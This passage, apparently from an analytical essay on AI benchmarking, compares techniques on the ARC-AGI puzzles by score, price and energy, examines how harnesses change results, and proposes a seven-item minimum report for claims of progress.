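| A | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.14 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| C | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

A wins if success matters most, and B wins if all three measures matter equally. Both choices are defensible. C can't beat B with any positive weights, because B dominates it.

But C can still affect the result. With weights of 45% for success, 25% for energy and 30% for price, A beats B by 0.65 to 0.61. If C's maker stops selling it, A becomes the most expensive system left and its price score drops from 0.67 to 0. B then wins by 0.55 to 0.45, although neither A nor B has changed.

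A buyer can avoid this problem by converting every measure to dollars. If a completed task is worth v dollars and a failure does no harm, A is worth 0.9v − 0.20 per attempt and B is worth 0.6v − 0.10. A is the better choice when v is above about 33 cents. This is a sound way for one firm to choose, but it doesn't give a ranking for everybody, because v differs between users. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of a method that runs slightly faster but needs far more computation, which may be valuable to a large technology company but useless to a student.

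### Five techniques on the ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI grid puzzles are one of the few tests on which researchers have tried very different techniques. The non-profit ARC Prize runs the official tests and a yearly competition. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes how the main techniques of the time worked.

A brute-force program search combines hand-written operations on grids until it finds a program that turns every example input into its output. The number of possible programs grows very rapidly with their length. A language model can guide the search by proposing programs that are more likely to work. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples, and had the model debug the most promising failures. Test-time training instead adjusts a network's parameters using the examples in each new puzzle, and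 the network then produces the answer grid directly.

Small recursive networks, such as the Tiny Recursive Model, are a fourth technique, and large reasoning models are a fifth. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a small network with 150 million parameters, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) surveys the scores and prices of all kinds of systems.

Some of the puzzles are public, so developers can train on them or tune their systems to them. Only a small group can see the private set. The semi-private set is unpublished, but ARC Prize sends it to AI companies' servers during tests, so it could leak. The survey found eight systems with both public and semi-private scores, and the semi-private scores were 5 to 38 points lower. In the table, "verified" means that ARC Prize or its competition scored the system on unpublished puzzles.

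| Technique | System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle | Date | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force search | icecuber | 20% | Unknown | 2020 | Private, verified |
| Brute-force search | alijs | 40% | $0.10 or less | Nov 2024 | Private, verified |
| Test-time training | the ARChitects | 53.5% | $0.10 or less | Nov 2024 | Private, verified |
| Guided program search | Greenblatt | 43% | Disputed | 2024 | Semi-private, verified |
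| Guided program search | Berman | 53.6% | $29 | 2024 | Semi-private, verified |
| Reasoning model | OpenAI o3, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 (disputed) | Dec 2024 | Semi-private, verified |
| Reasoning model | OpenAI o3, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 | Dec 2024 | Semi-private, verified |
| Reasoning model | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.7% | $0.17 | Dec 2025 | Semi-private, verified |
| Small recursive network | Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | Unknown | Oct 2025 | Public, self-reported |
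| Small recursive network | BDH-CQ | 29.5% | $0.0007 | Aug 2026 | Public, self-reported |

At the end of 2024, test-time training and guided program search had nearly the same success rate, at 53.5% and 53.6%, but program search cost at least 290 times as much per puzzle. The competition limited each entry to about $10 of computing for 100 puzzles, or about $0.10 each, while Berman's program search cost $29 per puzzle.

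Chollet and colleagues concluded that a score now depends on both the technique and its compute budget. A search can almost always do better by running longer. They estimated that Greenblatt's method could reach 85% by trying about 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. The two rows for o3 show the same effect, with the score rising 12 points at 175 times the price.

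Some of the prices are doubtful. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) puts Greenblatt's system at about $400 a puzzle, but at that price the 100 semi-private puzzles would cost $40,000, four times the leaderboard's spending limit. For o3's cheaper run, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) gives $200 instead of $26.

The BDH-CQ price is the cost of renting an Nvidia H200 chip for 0.85 seconds at $3 an hour. The paper says this point extends the frontier, because no system on ARC Prize's leaderboard scored as high at as low a price. The comparison favors BDH-CQ because it sets a public-set score against semi-private ones and a chip's rental cost against retail prices. The point might still stay on the frontier in a fairer comparison, because nothing can dominate the cheapest system in a group, however low its score. Martínez-Plumed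 and colleagues would therefore ignore the extremes of a frontier if no user values them.

A small network can use more energy than a large one. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and scores 20% on the same puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). It needs about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming GPU because it trains from scratch on each one. That takes 67 watt-hours at the GPU's rated 200 watts. BDH-CQ has 2,000 times as many parameters but uses about 0.17 watt-hours per puzzle at the H200's rated 700 watts, about a 400th as much.

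However, CompressARC needs no training beforehand. If training BDH-CQ took 200 kilowatt-hours, roughly what the Tiny Recursive Model needed, CompressARC would use less energy in total when solving fewer than about 3,000 puzzles.

### The frontier on harder puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with harder puzzles. All the scores below are verified, and all but NVARC's come from the semi-private set.

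| System | Technique | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle | Date | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | Test-time training | 24.0% (private set) | $0.20 | Nov 2025 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Reasoning model | 33.6% | $0.23 | Dec 2025 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning model | 31% | $0.81 | Dec 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Reasoning model | 37.6% | $2.20 | Dec 2025 | Yes |
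| GPT-5.2 Pro | Reasoning model | 54.2% | $15.72 | Dec 2025 | Yes |
| Poetiq | Program that calls Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly | 54.0% | $30.57 | Dec 2025 | No |
| Modality-driven search | Program that calls several models repeatedly | 72.9% | $38.99 | By June 2026 | Yes |

Most of the systems on this frontier are reasoning models. NVARC is on it by a margin of three cents, but it ran under much tighter conditions. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), competition entries had to solve 240 puzzles in 12 hours on four modest GPUs with no internet access, which allows 12 minutes of GPU time per puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) describes NVARC as a combination of a test-time-trained model and parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, so it isn't a pure example of its technique.

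Small differences in score can decide which systems are on the frontier, and many of these differences are noise. ARC Prize tests each system only once. With 120 puzzles, a score of 54% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the 0.2-point gap between GPT-5.2 Pro and Poetiq's program is too small to show which is better. If Poetiq's program had scored 0.2 points higher than GPT-5.2 Pro instead, it would be on the frontier despite costing twice as much.

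Comparing results from different test sets can also make one system look better on every measure when it isn't. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports 76.1% for $19.69 on the public puzzles, and describes its system as both cheaper and more accurate than an entry that scored 54.0% for $30.57 on the semi-private set. On the semi-private set, the paper's system cost $38.99, so it was more accurate but not cheaper. The paper attributes the higher cost to failed requests to OpenAI's servers, which is plausible, since 84% of the system's requests to GPT-5.2 failed even in the public run.

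None of these prices includes training, so developers can lower them by moving work from the test into training. A company can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them so that it needs less reasoning during the test. ARC Prize suspects that something like this has happened, perhaps unintentionally. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC-AGI's code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither the puzzles nor the code.

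### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the earlier static puzzles with small games in which players must work out the rules and the goal themselves. The score depends on action efficiency, which compares the number of moves a system needs with the number needed by people who are new to the game (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

A model plays through a harness, software that shows it each position, controls what it remembers and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and the model keeps only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations instead of cutting them off. The table shows results at three of the six levels of reasoning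 effort, with the total cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Every run with the Provider Adapter dominates every run with the Standard harness, including those at the three levels left out of the table. Astra did better and cost less with reasoning switched off in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

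OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. The harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol scored 38.3% and wrote a sixth as many tokens.

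Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own coverage did too. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. That gain is still very large and is good evidence that the model itself improved.

It is harder to say how much of the other 37 points to attribute to the harness. If the Provider Adapter had nearly tripled Sol's score on these games, as OpenAI's settings did on the public ones, Sol would have scored about 22%. Changing the harness first would then account for about 15 points of the rise from 7.8% to 99.9%, and changing the model would account for the other 77. Changing the model first adds 55 points, and changing the harness then adds 37. The split depends on the order because the better model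 gains more from the better harness.

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about whether testing every model with the same harness is fair. OpenAI argues that its models were trained with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it tests them in conditions customers never encounter. ARC Prize replies that a truly general system should manage without special help, and it now publishes both Standard harness and Provider Adapter scores. The Provider Adapter score is more useful for choosing a product, and the Standard score for comparing models from different companies.

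Harnesses also make it harder to attribute a result to one technique. A third harness let Astra run code, and Astra wrote its own search algorithms and planners for each game, including a maze solver. Its results came partly from a language model and partly from the kind of search that chess programs use.

### A minimum report

Suppose a developer claims that one technique has overtaken another. To check this, we need to know that both did the same task to the same standard, how often each succeeded, and what each used up. Seven items cover this:

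| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Task and success threshold | Test set, attempts allowed, harness, and what counts as success |
| Success rate | Share of tasks completed, with the number of tasks and runs |
| Operations in native units | Programs tried, tokens written, positions searched or spikes sent |
| Energy | Watt-hours per attempt and the measurement boundary, with training listed separately |
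| Price | What a buyer pays per attempt, including failed requests |
| Human effort | Hours spent preparing the system for this kind of task, and hours for each new task |
| Date | When the test took place, and on which version |

With these figures, anyone can calculate energy and price per completed task and place the system on a frontier. Operations are counted in each technique's own units because no conversion between techniques is reliable. Within one technique, the counts still show whether a saving came from performing fewer operations or from reducing the energy or price of each one. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, for example, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

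Energy and price need separate entries because they can give very different impressions, even when people do the task. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It also calculated that the energy their brains used would cost $0.00067 if bought as electricity, about 1/19,000 of the payment.

Human effort is the easiest cost to leave out of a comparison. In November 2026 the Swedish company Unizen AI announced that its software had beaten leading AI models on a benchmark of 60 research tasks while running on a laptop, at an estimated cost of $0.20. The company put the best rival's cost at about $1,550. The score is unofficial, and the $0.20 covers only electricity and wear on the laptop. The software solves each task with a mathematical model built for that task. If each model took a person one hour to build, at $50 an hour, the labor would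 add $3,000, about twice the rival's estimated cost.

Few researchers report even part of this. In the ARC survey, only 9 of 80 papers gave both a cost and a score. Energy and human hours take more work to measure than price, so requiring all seven items would probably leave many blanks at first. Leaving an item blank is still better than counting it as zero without saying so.

### When people need one number

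One objection is that seven items are too many. A regulator needs a threshold that companies can check, a forecaster needs a series to extrapolate, and few ministers will study a frontier. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize considered time, compute, data and risk, and deliberately replaced them all with a single measure, action efficiency, which has the benefit of allowing a direct comparison with people.

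The frontier also becomes less selective as we add measures. Suppose ten systems rank in random order on each measure, independently of the other measures. With two measures, an average of 2.9 systems will be on the frontier. With three the average is 5.1, and with all nine dimensions from the 2018 list it is 9.8, so the frontier rules out almost none of them. Real measures aren't independent, but this problem is still a good reason to choose two or three measures for a given question.

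A frontier can also be summarized by single numbers, such as the lowest price of reaching a fixed score, which Epoch AI tracks for language models. For 75% on ARC-AGI-1, that price fell about 150-fold in a year, from $26 with o3 in December 2024 to $0.17 with Gemini 3 Flash Preview. If o3 actually cost $200, the price fell nearly 1,200-fold.

At the 50% threshold, unlike at 75%, Gemini 3 Flash Preview brought no saving, because test-time training had already passed 50% in November 2024 for $0.10 or less. The test sets differ, though, and one figure is a limit on computing while the other is a retail price. A forecaster who saw only the 75% series would conclude that the cost of reaching any score on these puzzles was falling very quickly. Tracking two or three thresholds is enough to avoid that mistake.

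The low-resource end of the frontier also matters for policy. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that a dangerous ability becomes a much greater risk once it needs few resources, because more people can then misuse it. This can happen without any change in the record score.

Each choice of measure loses some information. Action efficiency counts only moves in the game, so a system can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. Astra, using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of levels, but that run cost as much as about 1,360 human attempts, before bonuses. A weighted score includes price, but the score alone doesn't show the trade-off, which depends on weights that somebody had to choose.

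A series at a fixed threshold doesn't show progress above it, and it becomes meaningless once developers have trained on the test. The full report avoids these problems but leaves the judgement to readers, who may pick the number they already know.

The frontier excludes systems that may still be useful. In the first ARC-AGI competition in 2020, the winning program solved 20% of the private puzzles, so it dominated every other entry on success alone. But the entries solved different puzzles, and a combination of all of them solved 49%.
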